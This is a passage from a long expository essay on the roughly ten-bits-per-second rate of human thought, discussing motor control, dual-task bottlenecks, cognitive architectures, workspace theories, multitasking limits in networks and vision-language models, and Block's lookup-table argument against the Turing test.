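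The theory derives such a structure from what each part of a system, in its present state, does to the other parts. It identifies the set of parts that is hardest to divide without losing causal power. The causes and effects within that set, and their overlaps, are supposed to make up the experience, and Φ (phi) measures how much experience there is. Φ can differ sharply from a count of bits. Two separate cables carry twice as many bits as one, but adding the second cable adds no integrated information because neither affects the other. A person sitting silently before a view can have a rich experience while her throughput is zero, and a machine may have no experience even if it copies text at a million bits per second.

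In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. In practice nobody can compute Φ for anything as large as a brain, so the theory gives no figure to compare with ten bits per second. Even without the theory, it follows from Shannon's definitions that the number of bits in a message doesn't measure what the sender saw or felt. A slow channel implies a thin experience only if experience is the same thing as access, and the measurements can't establish that.

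### The control of movement

In a Comment in Nature Neuroscience, *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025), the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and J. Andrew Pruszynski accept that deliberate cognition is slow but object that the figure omits the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the brain's neurons. Sauerbrei had already told The New York Times that including actions such as standing, walking and recovering from a trip would produce "a vastly higher bit rate". He called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

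The objection is partly about wording. Zheng and Meister acknowledge fast muscle control, which they assign to the outer brain. But they also write that human behaviours, "including motor function", have a speed limit of 10 bits per second. That claim is broader than their motor evidence, which comes from typing, video games and aimed arm movements. None of their twelve activities requires anyone to keep their balance.

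They also could not exclude balance as noise, the way they exclude the force of a typist's keystrokes. When someone trips, the movements of her legs and arms depend closely on how she tripped, and they determine whether she falls. If the task is to stay upright, those movements carry information by the same formula that applies to typing. To measure that information, an experimenter could put people on a platform that jolts in unpredictable directions and calculate how much the jolts reveal about the movements that follow.

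It is hard to guess how high the rate would be. Zheng and Meister did a related calculation using published recordings of a tethered fly that tried to turn as its surroundings rotated, and got an information rate of 0.62 bits per second. A single neuron in the fly's visual system carries information about the same kind of motion at about a hundred times that rate. Fast, automatic control can therefore have a low information rate, at least along one dimension. A fly in free flight controls several dimensions at once, as Zheng and Meister point out, and a person who trips controls many more.

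The neuron count also calls for caution. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains roughly four-fifths of the brain's neurons and is best known for coordinating movement. But parts of it connect to the prefrontal cortex and contribute to thinking, so one can't assign all its neurons to movement or assume they are all idle during a deliberate task.

For the two arguments about machines, the omission matters most if "intelligence" includes what people do with their bodies. A machine wouldn't need good balance to match people at writing or mathematics, but a kitchen robot would need it to do its work. The Comment also offers an ordinary explanation for part of the brain's size, since a large share of the brain's neurons may serve tasks that the ten-bit figure leaves out.

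### How many bits are in a posture

A rough calculation by the head of a company with an interest in the matter gives some idea of what the body could convey. Paradromics develops implants that record from the brain at high data rates. Its founder, Matt Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, considers 14 joint groups: the shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles on each side, plus the spine and the neck. He allows each group 10 positions and samples them 10 times a second. A choice among 10 positions is 3.32 bits, so:

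14 joints × 3.32 bits × 10 per second ≈ 465 bits/s

That is about ten times the top of the slow channel's range. Angle uses the number to argue that the mind is slow compared with the body, not to claim that people choose their postures at this rate. He notes that a body could write a different sentence with each hand while speaking, but the mind can't manage it.

Describing any sequence of postures on this grid takes 465 bits per second, but this includes sequences that no body could perform. The calculation treats every position as equally likely at every moment, so an elbow could be straight, fully bent and straight again within two-tenths of a second. If each joint could only stay where it is or move one step either way between samples, it would have 3 options, or 1.58 bits, and the total would fall to 222 bits per second. If each joint could also change course only every half second,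 the total would be 44 bits per second, which is within the range of the slow channel.

These figures still assume that the joints move independently. In walking, the hips, knees and ankles follow a regular pattern, and anyone who knows the walker's speed and the phase of her stride can predict most of their movement. As with the scratched toe, the result also depends on how finely the observer measures. Angle mentions that the body has over 200 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). With 100 positions for each, the same calculation gives about 13,000 bits per second. Without a task, neither 465 nor 13,000 bits per second is a rate of selected information.

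*Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* (2011), a paper on the capacity of the human motor system, proposes finding out which details of a movement people control by having them repeat it and counting only what they can reproduce. A dancer who repeats a sequence closely controls its details, but an infant can't repeat its waving at will, so the waving isn't evidence of capacity, however complex it looks. The method is an alternative to Fitts's measure, which, according to the paper, doesn't suit skilled movement because it covers only movement towards external targets and leaves out the simultaneous movement of several body parts.

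A dancer reproducing a learned dance, however, doesn't choose each movement as she performs it. Suppose she knows 1,000 ten-second sequences and performs whichever one a choreographer calls for. Each sequence takes 4,650 bits to describe on Angle's grid, but selecting one of the 1,000 conveys only about 10 bits, or 1 bit per second, because everything after the choice follows from what she has learned. A dancer who improvised or had to adjust to an unpredictable partner would make more choices.

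The share of the 465 bits per second that is selected information therefore depends on what the person is doing, and it is probably small for practised movement. For unpractised movement, a generous estimate is 168 bits per second. People who aim or track with one hand reach about 12 bits per second at best, and the estimate assumes that all 14 joint groups could do as well simultaneously and independently. Nobody can deliberately steer 14 joint groups independently, but reflexes might come closer than deliberate control does.

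Angle also argues that the loops linking sensation and movement are part of experience even where they add little to the bit count. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. The decision is worth one bit per picture, and Fitts's measure would add a few bits for the accuracy of the throw. The player also sees a particular cat, feels the ball and corrects her arm, and Angle counts all of this as part of her inner experience.

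His point serves the case for high-bandwidth implants, which his company wants to sell, but it is sound within its limits. People who want to see the Grand Canyon won't settle for a description of it. It is less clear whether the fast corrections themselves are conscious. Angle mentions the cerebellum, which compares the intended movement with the actual one. Using integrated information theory, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi instead hold that the cerebellum's modules are too separate to support more than very small structures of experience. The player may feel the throw but not the corrections that steady it.

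### Whether thought runs faster than its expression

Many people feel that they think much faster than they can speak or write. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding Neuralink, a company that implants electrodes in the brain. He said in 2018 that people have "a bandwidth problem" because communicating through the fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister call the belief the "Musk illusion" and explain it as another form of subjective inflation. In the next second a person could have any one of about a thousand (2¹⁰) thoughts, which makes it feel as though she could have them all at once, when they actually come one after another. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's implant would serve him no better than a telephone, because he would communicate with the computer at only about 10 bits per second.

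Typing does slow most people down somewhat. The average typist manages about 4 bits per second, while adults read at about 20, so a better interface could make writing several times faster. Speaking already provides much of that gain. Musk hoped for a far larger one, which would require people to form finished thoughts much faster than anyone can speak.

Mental arithmetic is evidence against such a stream. Most people need minutes to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, if they can do it at all. The answer has at most six digits, which take a couple of seconds to say, so slow speech can't explain the delay. If people could think in steps hundreds of times faster than they talk, they would finish almost at once. Other kinds of thought might differ, since arithmetic depends heavily on holding intermediate results in memory, but the example shows that deliberate reasoning can be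 slow even when it involves no speech or movement.

Throughput measurements count only results, so they can't show how much unconscious processing produced them. A doctor who chooses one diagnosis out of a thousand conveys about 10 bits, whether she considered three candidates or her brain compared all thousand without her noticing. Jiang considers the size of any hidden stream an open question, but gives a reason to doubt that it runs orders of magnitude faster than behaviour. Mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution, yet the main rhythms of their electrical activity stayed at similar frequencies. One proposed explanation is that the brain has to match the timing of muscles, whose basic proteins have changed little across mammals. If so, the brain would have had no use for producing plans hundreds of times faster than the body could act on them.

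This argument from evolution concerns the pace of a single stream, so it has less force against the idea that many streams run side by side at an ordinary pace. There is good evidence that the brain prepares more than it expresses. Jiang notes that a word can become active as one of several candidates in the language system, and that the brain can prepare an action and then cancel it. An implant with enough electrodes might detect all of these. But a word that the user considered and rejected is not one she meant to say, so the device would still have to wait for her to select or confirm a word. Recording more candidates could improve the device's guesses and spare her some selections, but it wouldn't make her decide faster.

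The sufficiency argument assumes that people's general intelligence passes through the slow channel. Unexpressed candidates are consistent with this if the channel still has to choose among them. But the choice may depend on a lot of parallel work that isn't counted in the ten bits per second, and a machine with an equally narrow channel would need some equivalent of that work.

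## Why people do one thing at a time

The channel might be slow because people make their choices one at a time. Someone who could follow a hundred lines of thought at once, each at ten bits per second, would have a throughput of a thousand bits per second. Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap between sensory input and behaviour to the brain processing sensory input in parallel but making choices serially. The primary visual cortex has about 10,000 modules of about 100,000 neurons each, all working on different patches of the image at once. A chess grandmaster, by contrast, considers possible moves one after another, though examining them all at once would be a powerful advantage.

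However, a serial process need not be slow. A simple computer processor executes one instruction at a time but may execute a billion per second. Before drawing lessons for machines, one needs to know whether human thought has a serial bottleneck, a stage that can handle only one task or decision at a time, and if so, what causes it.

### Two signals in quick succession

The main evidence for a bottleneck is an effect called the psychological refractory period. In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and says whether it is high or low, and shortly afterwards sees a letter and presses the matching key. The experimenter varies the gap between the two signals. *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviewed some sixty years of such experiments. As the gap shrinks, the first response usually stays as fast while the second slows down. At short gaps, every millisecond taken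 off the gap adds nearly a millisecond to the second reaction time.

Pashler explains this by dividing each task into stages. The person perceives the signal, chooses a response and carries it out. Perception and movement can overlap with the other task, but the second choice can't begin until the first is finished. Suppose perception takes 100 milliseconds, choice 200 and movement 100, so that each task takes 400 milliseconds on its own. The first choice then ends 300 milliseconds after the first signal, with these results for the second task:

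| Gap between signals (ms) | Second choice begins (ms after first signal) | Second response (ms after first signal) | Second reaction time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 500 | 800 | 400 |
| 200 | 300 | 600 | 400 |
| 100 | 300 | 600 | 500 |
| 0 | 300 | 600 | 600 |

When the two signals are 200 milliseconds apart or less, the second response comes 600 milliseconds after the first signal, so showing the letter earlier only lengthens the wait between the letter and the response to it.

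Pashler compares the bottleneck to a bank with one teller. A customer who arrives just behind another can fill in her deposit slip while she waits, and filling it in slowly doesn't delay her if the teller is still busy. Similarly, a dim letter takes longer to recognise but should hardly delay the second response when the gap is short. Several experiments confirmed this. But a customer who needs three extra minutes at the counter always leaves three minutes later. Likewise, making the second choice harder should add the same delay at every gap. McCann and Johnston tested this with people who pressed keys according to the size of a shape. Shuffling which sizes went with which keys added about 60 milliseconds, whatever the gap.

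The theory also predicts that once a person has chosen the first response, the time spent carrying it out should not delay the second. Pashler and Christian tested this by having people answer the first signal with three key presses instead of one. The three presses took 489 milliseconds longer to finish than the single press, but they delayed the second response by only 64 milliseconds.

These tests place the bottleneck between perception and movement. It appears even when people answer with a hand and the voice, or with the voice and a foot, so competition for the same muscles can't explain it. Easy perception doesn't have to wait. For example, people could search a display for a green T among green Os and red Ts almost as accurately while choosing a response to a tone. But recalling the second word of a memorised pair and mentally rotating an image both have to wait. So the bottleneck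 affects operations that people need for reasoning, as well as choosing which key to press.

The delays don't prove that choices are strictly serial, because capacity-sharing theories can also explain them. According to these theories, people can work on two choices at once but must divide a fixed amount of mental capacity between them. In the example with no gap, suppose the two choices share capacity equally. Each then runs at half speed and takes 400 milliseconds instead of 200, and both responses come after 600 milliseconds. The bottleneck theory predicts the same time for the second response but an earlier first response. Pashler notes that the first response slows down in some experiments. Where it doesn't, people may have given nearly all their capacity to the first task, following instructions to prioritize it. *Investigating differential practice effects on cued task-order coordination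 and coordination adjustment*, a recent study of training, relies mainly on the bottleneck model but names capacity sharing as an alternative.

This dispute doesn't affect throughput. A choice among four equally likely responses carries 2 bits. A person who spends 0.4 seconds making two such choices processes 4 bits, or 10 bits per second, whether she makes them one after the other or both at once at half speed. The ten-bit figure therefore can't show by itself that people think serially.

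### What practice changes

Perhaps people could make two choices at once but usually decide not to. David Meyer and David Kieras developed this idea in *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance* (1997), using a computer model called EPIC (executive-process interactive control). EPIC stores its skills as production rules ("if these conditions hold, do this") and can apply the rules for two tasks simultaneously, although its simulated eyes, hands and voice are still limited. In EPIC, the refractory period is the result of a strategy. People hold back the second response until the first is safely under way because experimenters tell them to answer the first signal first.

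Meyer, Kieras and their collaborators then dropped that instruction in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (Schumacher et al., 2001). Eight students said a number for the pitch of a tone and pressed a key for the position of a circle. The tone and circle came at the same moment, the students could answer in any order, and they earned money for fast responses. After five sessions and about 2,000 trials of each task, the key press took 283 milliseconds when the students did both tasks and 279 when they did only that one. The spoken answer took 456 milliseconds with both tasks and 445 alone. According to the paper, a bottleneck should have slowed at least one of the tasks by 100 milliseconds or more.

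The same students then did the two tasks under the usual instructions, with the tone first. The interference came back. Their key presses slowed as the gap got shorter, and their errors rose from 2.6 to 12 per cent.

A bottleneck could still explain this result, because the key press was much faster than the spoken answer and the students may have finished choosing the key before they began to choose the word. Schumacher and colleagues therefore made the key task harder, until each task took about 466 milliseconds alone. Five of eleven new participants still combined the tasks almost perfectly, slowing by an average of 14 milliseconds. Another four slowed by about 170 milliseconds. The researchers suggest that some people schedule their tasks daringly and others cautiously.

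Even this result can still be explained by a bottleneck that practice has hidden. Practice shortens the time people need to make each choice. If a choice takes only 50 milliseconds, the two choices can easily happen at different moments within tasks that each last nearly half a second. A press release from Martin Luther University Halle-Wittenberg (Leonhardt, 2026, *Psychology*) describes three experiments that support this explanation. Torsten Schubert, Roman Liepelt and Tilo Strobach had people judge the size of a circle by hand and the pitch of a sound by voice, for up to twelve days. The participants became faster and more accurate, but small changes to the tasks made them slower and caused more errors. Schubert and his colleagues conclude that the brain had learned to arrange its steps so that they no longer interfered with each other. *Multi-tasking costs in triple-task performance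 despite dual-task preparation* also reports that people trained on two tasks still perform worse when they take on a third.

Much longer practice may take a task out of the bottleneck. In *Extensive experience remodels neural task circuitry to increase automaticity of categorization*, Cox, Scholl and colleagues (2025) trained people to sort computer-generated images of cars into two arbitrary categories. They recorded brain activity after about 4 hours of practice and again after about 16 more, when each person had done some 30,000 trials. Areas of the visual cortex that had at first responded to the shapes of the cars now responded to their category. These areas had also become less coupled to the prefrontal cortex and more coupled to areas that control movement. The more a person's coupling to the prefrontal cortex fell, the more they tended to improve at doing a second task alongside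 the sorting.

Maximilian Riesenhuber, the senior researcher, says in Georgetown University's *Georgetown Researchers Show How Brain Rewires Itself To Enable True Multitasking* (2026) that the brain really can do two things at once. Pedro (2026) objects in *This Study Does Not Show That We Can Multitask* that the experiment shows automaticity, and that two decisions that both need attention still compete. They disagree mostly about what counts as multitasking, since on both accounts the practised task no longer uses the stage that other tasks need.

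The evidence for this is still thin. The study had only 11 participants, according to Particle News' *Extensive practice rewires the brain to run learned tasks without frontal control* (2026), and a correlation across so few people is unreliable. Lehigh University's *The Brain's Shortcut to Mastering New Skills* describes the second task as watching for coloured disks at the edge of the screen. That is a weaker test than a second fast choice would be, because easy perception can overlap with choosing anyway, as Pashler's review shows. *Cognitive Capacity Limits Are Remediated by Practice-Induced Plasticity* links the benefits of practice to different parts of the brain, specifically the connection between the putamen, a structure deep in the brain, and an area of the frontal cortex involved in planning movements.

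There may also be more than one limit. Hirsch, Koch and Bock (2026), in *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts*, found that switching between tasks slowed people by the same amount whether or not the tasks overlapped. Deciding which task to do may therefore be a separate step from choosing a response within it, although both steps could still draw on the same limited resource.

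If the results on long practice hold up, the bottleneck applies to tasks for which the brain has no dedicated circuit. Building such a circuit took about twenty hours of practice just to tell two kinds of car apart. People can't prepare this way for tasks they have never encountered, and handling unfamiliar tasks is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

### One step every fifty milliseconds

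Researchers have built the serial limit into several cognitive architectures, which are theories of the mind's fixed structures and processes, often written as programs. In ACT-R, which John Anderson and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, only one production rule can fire at a time, about every 50 milliseconds. If several rules match the situation, the program picks the one with the highest estimated usefulness. Byrne and Anderson (2001) combined ACT-R with modules for perception and movement like those in EPIC. Each module, including the one for cognition, does one thing at a time, but the modules run in parallel. The combined program reproduces the refractory period because it can't make two choices at once, though it can choose the next response while a hand carries out the last one. It can also accommodate the students' near-perfect time-sharing, since a practised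 choice may need only one rule.

Soar, an architecture by John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, has its serial step in a slightly different place. All the rules that match fire together to propose and compare possible actions, called operators, and Soar then selects one. When the rules don't settle which operator is best, Soar treats the choice as a new problem and works on it before continuing.

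*A Standard Model of the Mind* (2017), by Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom, describes what ACT-R, Soar and a third architecture, Sigma, have in common. In the model, a person's working memory holds information about the current situation, and each cycle of about 50 milliseconds uses it to select one deliberate act. Much processing happens in parallel within and between modules, but complex behaviour comes from a long sequence of these cycles. The model is meant to cover "human-like minds", which can include artificial ones.

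The agreement among these architectures is weak evidence for a serial bottleneck. Their designers chose the serial step, partly to fit human data and partly to keep behaviour coherent, and EPIC fits much of the same data without it. But the cycle allows a useful calculation. Fifty milliseconds per cycle makes 20 cycles per second, so:

10 bits/s ÷ 20 cycles/s = 0.5 bits per cycle

At one cycle every 50 milliseconds, the slow channel's range of 5 to 50 bits per second is 0.25 to 2.5 bits per cycle. That is very little for a system with many rules. If 1,024 rules were equally likely to fire, each firing would convey 10 bits, and 20 firings a second would convey 200 bits. So the serial cycle doesn't explain the ten-bit limit, and something else must keep the information per cycle low.

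Part of the reason is probably that many cycles fetch a fact from memory, move attention or update a goal without producing any visible action. In a familiar task, the situation also makes the next step fairly predictable, as the text so far does with a typist's next letter. And some steps depend on slower processes. At the rate Hyman measured, a choice among eight signals takes about 12 cycles. A program with one rule per signal could choose among eight as quickly as between two, which contradicts Hick's law. Darryl Schneider and Anderson proposed in 2011 that people retrieve the right response from memory, and that retrieval slows as the number of alternatives grows.

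The 50-millisecond cycle is an estimate for human brains and doesn't have to apply to a program with the same design. A program that ran one cycle per millisecond and still selected half a bit per cycle would have a throughput of 500 bits per second, while still doing only one thing at a time.

### A stage with room for one message

Architectures like ACT-R describe a serial step but do little to explain why a brain would have one. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, offers a reason. In this theory, the brain's specialised processes work in parallel, mostly unconsciously, and compete to place their contents in the workspace, a small store that broadcasts to all of them. When someone smells smoke, the broadcast lets her remember the stove, warn the others and get up, even if the processes for smell, memory, speech and movement have few direct connections. The store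 has to be small for this to work well, because the receiving processes could easily mix up two unrelated messages broadcast at once.

Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues propose that the workspace consists of neurons with long-distance connections, especially in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, and that information enters it in a sudden, widespread burst of activity called ignition. In 2012 Sébastien Marti, Mariano Sigman and Dehaene connected this to the refractory period. Their participants responded to a sound and then to a visual target hidden in a rapid series of distractors. Sometimes they responded late to the target, and sometimes they missed it. Early activity in the visual areas was the same in both cases. Later frontal activity, more than 350 milliseconds after the target, was delayed when they responded late and absent when they missed the target. This suggests that the delay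 arises at the stage where a stimulus becomes available to the rest of the brain.

The theory's claims about the brain have had mixed results in other tests. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a collaboration in which supporters of rival theories agreed on predictions in advance, published brain recordings from 256 people. According to the workspace theory, a second ignition should occur when a picture disappears, but the recordings mostly didn't show one. This counts against Dehaene's account of what happens in the brain during an experience, but not against the refractory period, for which the evidence is behavioural.

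In 2022, the computer scientists Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum described their Conscious Turing Machine, a mathematically precise version of the workspace. It has a very large number of processors and a short-term memory that holds exactly one "chunk" of information. At every clock tick, each processor submits a chunk with a number for its importance. The chunks compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the winner goes to the short-term memory, which broadcasts it to all the processors.

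The outcome of each match is random, but the odds favour the more important chunk. Suppose four processors submit chunks with weights of 6, 3, 1 and 0. The chunk with weight 6 meets the one with weight 3 and wins with probability 6/9. It then carries the combined weight of 9 into the final against the chunk with weight 1, and wins with probability 9/10. Its overall chance is:

6/9 × 9/10 = 6/10

A chunk's chance of winning the tournament equals its share of the total weight, however the matches are arranged. The machine needs no central judge to compare all the chunks. A tournament among a million chunks takes 20 rounds, since 2²⁰ is about a million.

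Once processors in the Blums' machine have communicated through the short-term memory, they can also form direct links and exchange information without it, much as sorting cars seems to bypass the prefrontal cortex after long practice. The model assumes that the short-term memory holds only one chunk at a time, so it can't explain why human thought is serial. But it does show that a serial stage can coordinate millions of parallel processors with very simple rules. The design doesn't fix the length of a tick, so a machine of this kind could run at any speed.

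### Where the limit might come from

Zheng and Meister suggest that people think about one thing at a time because of how nervous systems evolved. The first nervous systems probably guided small sea creatures towards food and away from predators. An animal following a smell is in only one place and can move in only one direction at a time, so it has no need to process several routes at once. On this view, human thinking reuses the same machinery to move through a space of ideas. They see a sign of this reuse in the cerebellum's connections to the prefrontal cortex. Memory champions also memorise items by imagining that they leave them along a route through a familiar place, which suggests that spatial movement comes more naturally to the brain than a list of digits.

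A 2020 study of rats provides some support for this. Kenneth Kay, Loren Frank and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus, a brain area for memory and navigation, while rats approached a fork in a maze. The neurons often alternated between representing the left path and the right path, about eight times a second. So even in navigation, the brain may consider its options one at a time.

But the argument explains only why an animal must choose one movement, not why it can't compare several routes at once before choosing. Comparing them would surely have helped it find food or escape. Vision also began in simple creatures, yet evolution made it massively parallel. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that the argument doesn't explain how the constraint is built into the brain's circuits.

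Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and their colleagues explain the limit as a drawback of learning quickly. Suppose someone sees the word RED in green ink. She has to name the ink colour and, at the same time, press a key for the word. Although one task connects ink to voice and the other connects the word to the hand, they can interfere because she also knows how to read words aloud. If reading aloud and pressing the key use the same internal representation of the word, activating it for the key press also sends "red" to the voice, and she may say "red" when she should say "green". Doing the tasks one after the other avoids the problem.

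With 10 kinds of input and 10 kinds of output, there are 100 tasks that connect one input to one output. At most 10 can run together, since each needs its own input and output. If every task has a separate internal representation, all 10 can run without interference, but the person has to learn 100 representations. If tasks with the same input share a representation, she has to learn only 10, but once she knows all 100 tasks she can do only one at a time, because running any two would also connect each one's input to the other's output.

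Real brains presumably fall between these extremes, but partial sharing doesn't help much. Samuel Feng, Cohen and colleagues found in 2014 that even modest overlap between tasks severely limits how many a network can do at once, and that making the network larger hardly raises the number. In simulations that Musslick and colleagues published in 2017, networks with more shared representations learned faster but were worse at multitasking. A serial limit can therefore be worth accepting, especially for a learner that often meets new tasks and has little time to practise them.

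This explanation also fits the effects of long practice. Patrick Cox, who led the study of car images, says in the Georgetown release that tasks become compatible when people can train fully separate circuits for them. The explanation is better supported than the one from navigation because it specifies a mechanism that researchers can build and test. Its weakness is that it predicts a limit on how many tasks a person can do at once, but not the ten-bits-per-second limit on how fast they can do any one of them.

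Laura Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Less is More*, they argue that narrow bandwidth improves thinking directly, because a brain with limited capacity must find short descriptions of the world, which encourages abstraction. One of their examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs, but the rules are the same for any number of discs. A learner who can't memorise a thousand moves has a good reason to look for the rule behind them.

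The argument is plausible, but Cohen and colleagues support it with a review of earlier research, not an experiment that compares wide and narrow channels in otherwise equal systems. It also doesn't explain well why people do one thing at a time, because a brain could compress each of a hundred streams into a short code and still process all of them together.

### Which explanations apply to machines

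Artificial neural networks have shown limits that resemble human ones. In 2024 Declan Campbell, Jonathan Cohen, Taylor Webb and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and other vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The models easily found an object that differed from the others in a single feature, such as colour, however many objects there were. When only a combination of features distinguished the target, they became less accurate as the number of objects grew. They also counted reliably only up to a handful of objects, as people do when they see a picture too briefly to count the objects one by one.

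Campbell and colleagues attribute these failures to the binding problem, the difficulty of keeping track of which features belong to which object. A network that uses the same representation of "red" for every red object can easily describe new combinations, but it can confuse a red square and a blue circle with a blue square and a red circle. People avoid such errors by attending to objects one at a time.

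In 2025, Rim Assouel, Campbell, Yoshua Bengio and Webb found that vision-language models use internal markers of position to keep objects separate, and traced binding errors to failures of those markers. The same year, Amirmohammad Izadi and colleagues drew horizontal lines across pictures and told the models to go through them row by row, which made GPT-4o considerably better at counting and visual search. Working in steps may help people for the same reason it helped GPT-4o.

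These experiments tested models that are now old, so they don't show what newer ones can do. They also involved several objects in one picture, whereas the refractory period involves two tasks. And they measured errors, while the human experiments mostly measured delays. Still, they support the view that interference between shared representations is a problem for learning systems in general, not just brains.

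Two tasks interfere when they activate the same representations at the same time, so a machine can avoid the conflict by running the second task on a second copy of the network. The copy needs more computing power but no additional learning. Companies already use one trained language model to answer many people at once, with separate activity for each conversation. A person can't copy her cortex, so she has to do one task at a time or spend weeks building a dedicated circuit.

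The evolutionary explanation doesn't apply to software, because software has no ancestor that followed smells and no single location. It partly applies to a robot, which has only one body to move but could still evaluate thousands of routes in parallel before setting off. The strategic explanation applies to any machine whose instructions require it to finish one task before starting another, but changing the instructions would remove the limit.

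The argument for a workspace applies wherever many processes have to produce one coherent decision. A machine could assign a hundred copies of itself to a hundred conversations at a party, but it would have to combine what they heard before acting on it. It would need a serial stage for this only when the decisions depend on each other, and that stage could be far faster than the human one and handle far more information at once. Chess programs already work this way. They examine many lines of play at once on separate processors, and only have to settle on one when they choose a move.

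## How much computing lies behind each bit

A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so choosing one conveys about 5 bits at most. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it examined about 200 million positions per second. At three minutes a move, it examined 36 billion positions to produce those 5 bits. Its throughput was 0.03 bits per second, hundreds of times lower than a typist's. A system with low throughput can therefore be doing a great deal of computing, and we can't tell how much from the throughput alone.

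Testing whether a number is prime is a more extreme case. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses the largest prime then known, 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, which has about 13 million digits. The usual test for such a number involves about 43 million squarings, each of a number with up to 13 million digits. That takes on the order of 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations to produce one bit, which indicates whether the number is prime.

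Two questions about the same fact can also differ greatly in difficulty. In an example Aaronson takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, most people can check that 43 × 37 is 1,591, but few can name the prime factors of 1,591. An ordinary computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no known method would let it recover the primes from their product within a lifetime.

At the other extreme, a program that copies a file has very high throughput but computes almost nothing. Comparing brains with machines therefore requires the ratio of computing to output. A more basic possibility, though, is that intelligent-looking output needs hardly any computing at all.

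### A machine that looks everything up

A lookup table is a stored list of answers. Someone who has memorized that 7 × 8 is 56 doesn't need to add up eight sevens. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes this kind of memorization as using memory to save computation, and asks whether enough memory could replace computation altogether.

Ned Block, the philosopher who distinguished access from experience, had taken this idea to its extreme in 1981. He was criticizing the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person or a program, and the program passes if the judge can't reliably tell which it is. Block imagined a machine with a table that holds a sensible reply to everything a judge could type at every point in an hour's conversation. The replies might be those of a fictional Aunt Bertha. To answer, the machine looks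 up the conversation so far and prints the reply stored next to it.

Such a machine would pass any test of up to an hour, but Block thought it clearly wasn't intelligent. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) explains his argument that the machine only relays Aunt Bertha's intelligence, as a telephone would. Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the same objection to Turing's test in 1956.

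The machine could converse at exactly the human rate of 10 bits per second while only searching through a list. So a slow channel doesn't logically require anything complicated behind it.

Someone or something still has to work out the replies. Drew McDermott, in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), argues that the table must cover every possible conversation instead of relying on vaguely imagined tricks, and that no group of sentient beings may create it by acting out the replies. Aunt Bertha would break the second rule if she composed the replies, since her brain would do the computing before the conversation began and the table would only store the results.

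### When the table outgrows the universe

The table also has a problem of size. Only the judge's messages multiply the entries, because the machine has one fixed reply to each. If the judge types at 10 bits per second, the number of different things she may have typed doubles every tenth of a second. There are about a thousand possibilities after one second, a million after two and 10³⁰ after ten. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and the table needs more entries than that after:

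log₂(10⁸⁰) / 10 bits/s = 266 / 10 ≈ 27 seconds

For a full hour, the number of entries has more than 10,000 digits.

It might be possible to store more than one entry per atom, so Shieber, a computer scientist, looked for the highest storage limit that physics might allow. Storing information in a region less than about 10⁻³⁵ metres across would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. One bit in every cube of that width makes 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. He estimated that at most 10⁷⁹ cubic metres of the universe could affect any one place, which gives 10¹⁸⁴ bits, and he raised this to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe.

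Other limits are lower. According to the holographic principle, a result from research on quantum gravity, the information that fits into a region depends on its surface area and not on its volume. This gives about 10¹²⁰ bits for the universe. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated 10⁹⁰ from the number of distinct quantum states. Here is how long a judge typing at 10 bits per second would need to exhaust each store, if every entry took only one bit:

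| Limit on the size of the table | Entries | Time until the table is too small |
|---|---|---|
| One entry per atom | 10⁸⁰ | 27 seconds |
| Lloyd's count of quantum states | 10⁹⁰ | 30 seconds |
| Holographic principle | 10¹²⁰ | 40 seconds |
| Shieber's most generous limit | 10²⁰⁰ | 66 seconds |
| A thousand more zeros | 10¹²⁰⁰ | under 7 minutes |

Shieber assumes a judge who speaks 200 words a minute, or about 17 bits per second, and concludes that less than a minute of conversation would expose a machine that had memorised its answers. Allowing for an error of a thousand orders of magnitude adds only a few minutes. Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that the table of answers could fit inside a head. Shieber replies that the holographic limit holds however finely matter can be divided.

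The table would have to be even larger than the figure of 10 bits per second implies, since that figure counts only ordinary English. If the judge may type any string of letters and spaces, ten characters per second carry 48 bits, and in under 6 seconds the table needs more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The machine could give the same puzzled reply to all nonsense, but it would first have to recognise nonsense, which takes computation. Covering only some of the conversations doesn't help much either. A table that covered one in a million would need 20 fewer bits, which at 10 bits per second allows only two more seconds of conversation.

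A much smaller table could still fool a judge if its makers knew the judge's questions beforehand. To address this, Shieber considers a machine that can handle no more than half of all possible conversations. Its chance of handling at least three-quarters of k conversations chosen at random is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. These odds are idealised, because real judges don't choose at random from all possible conversations. But the reasoning explains why surprising questions are better evidence than familiar ones.

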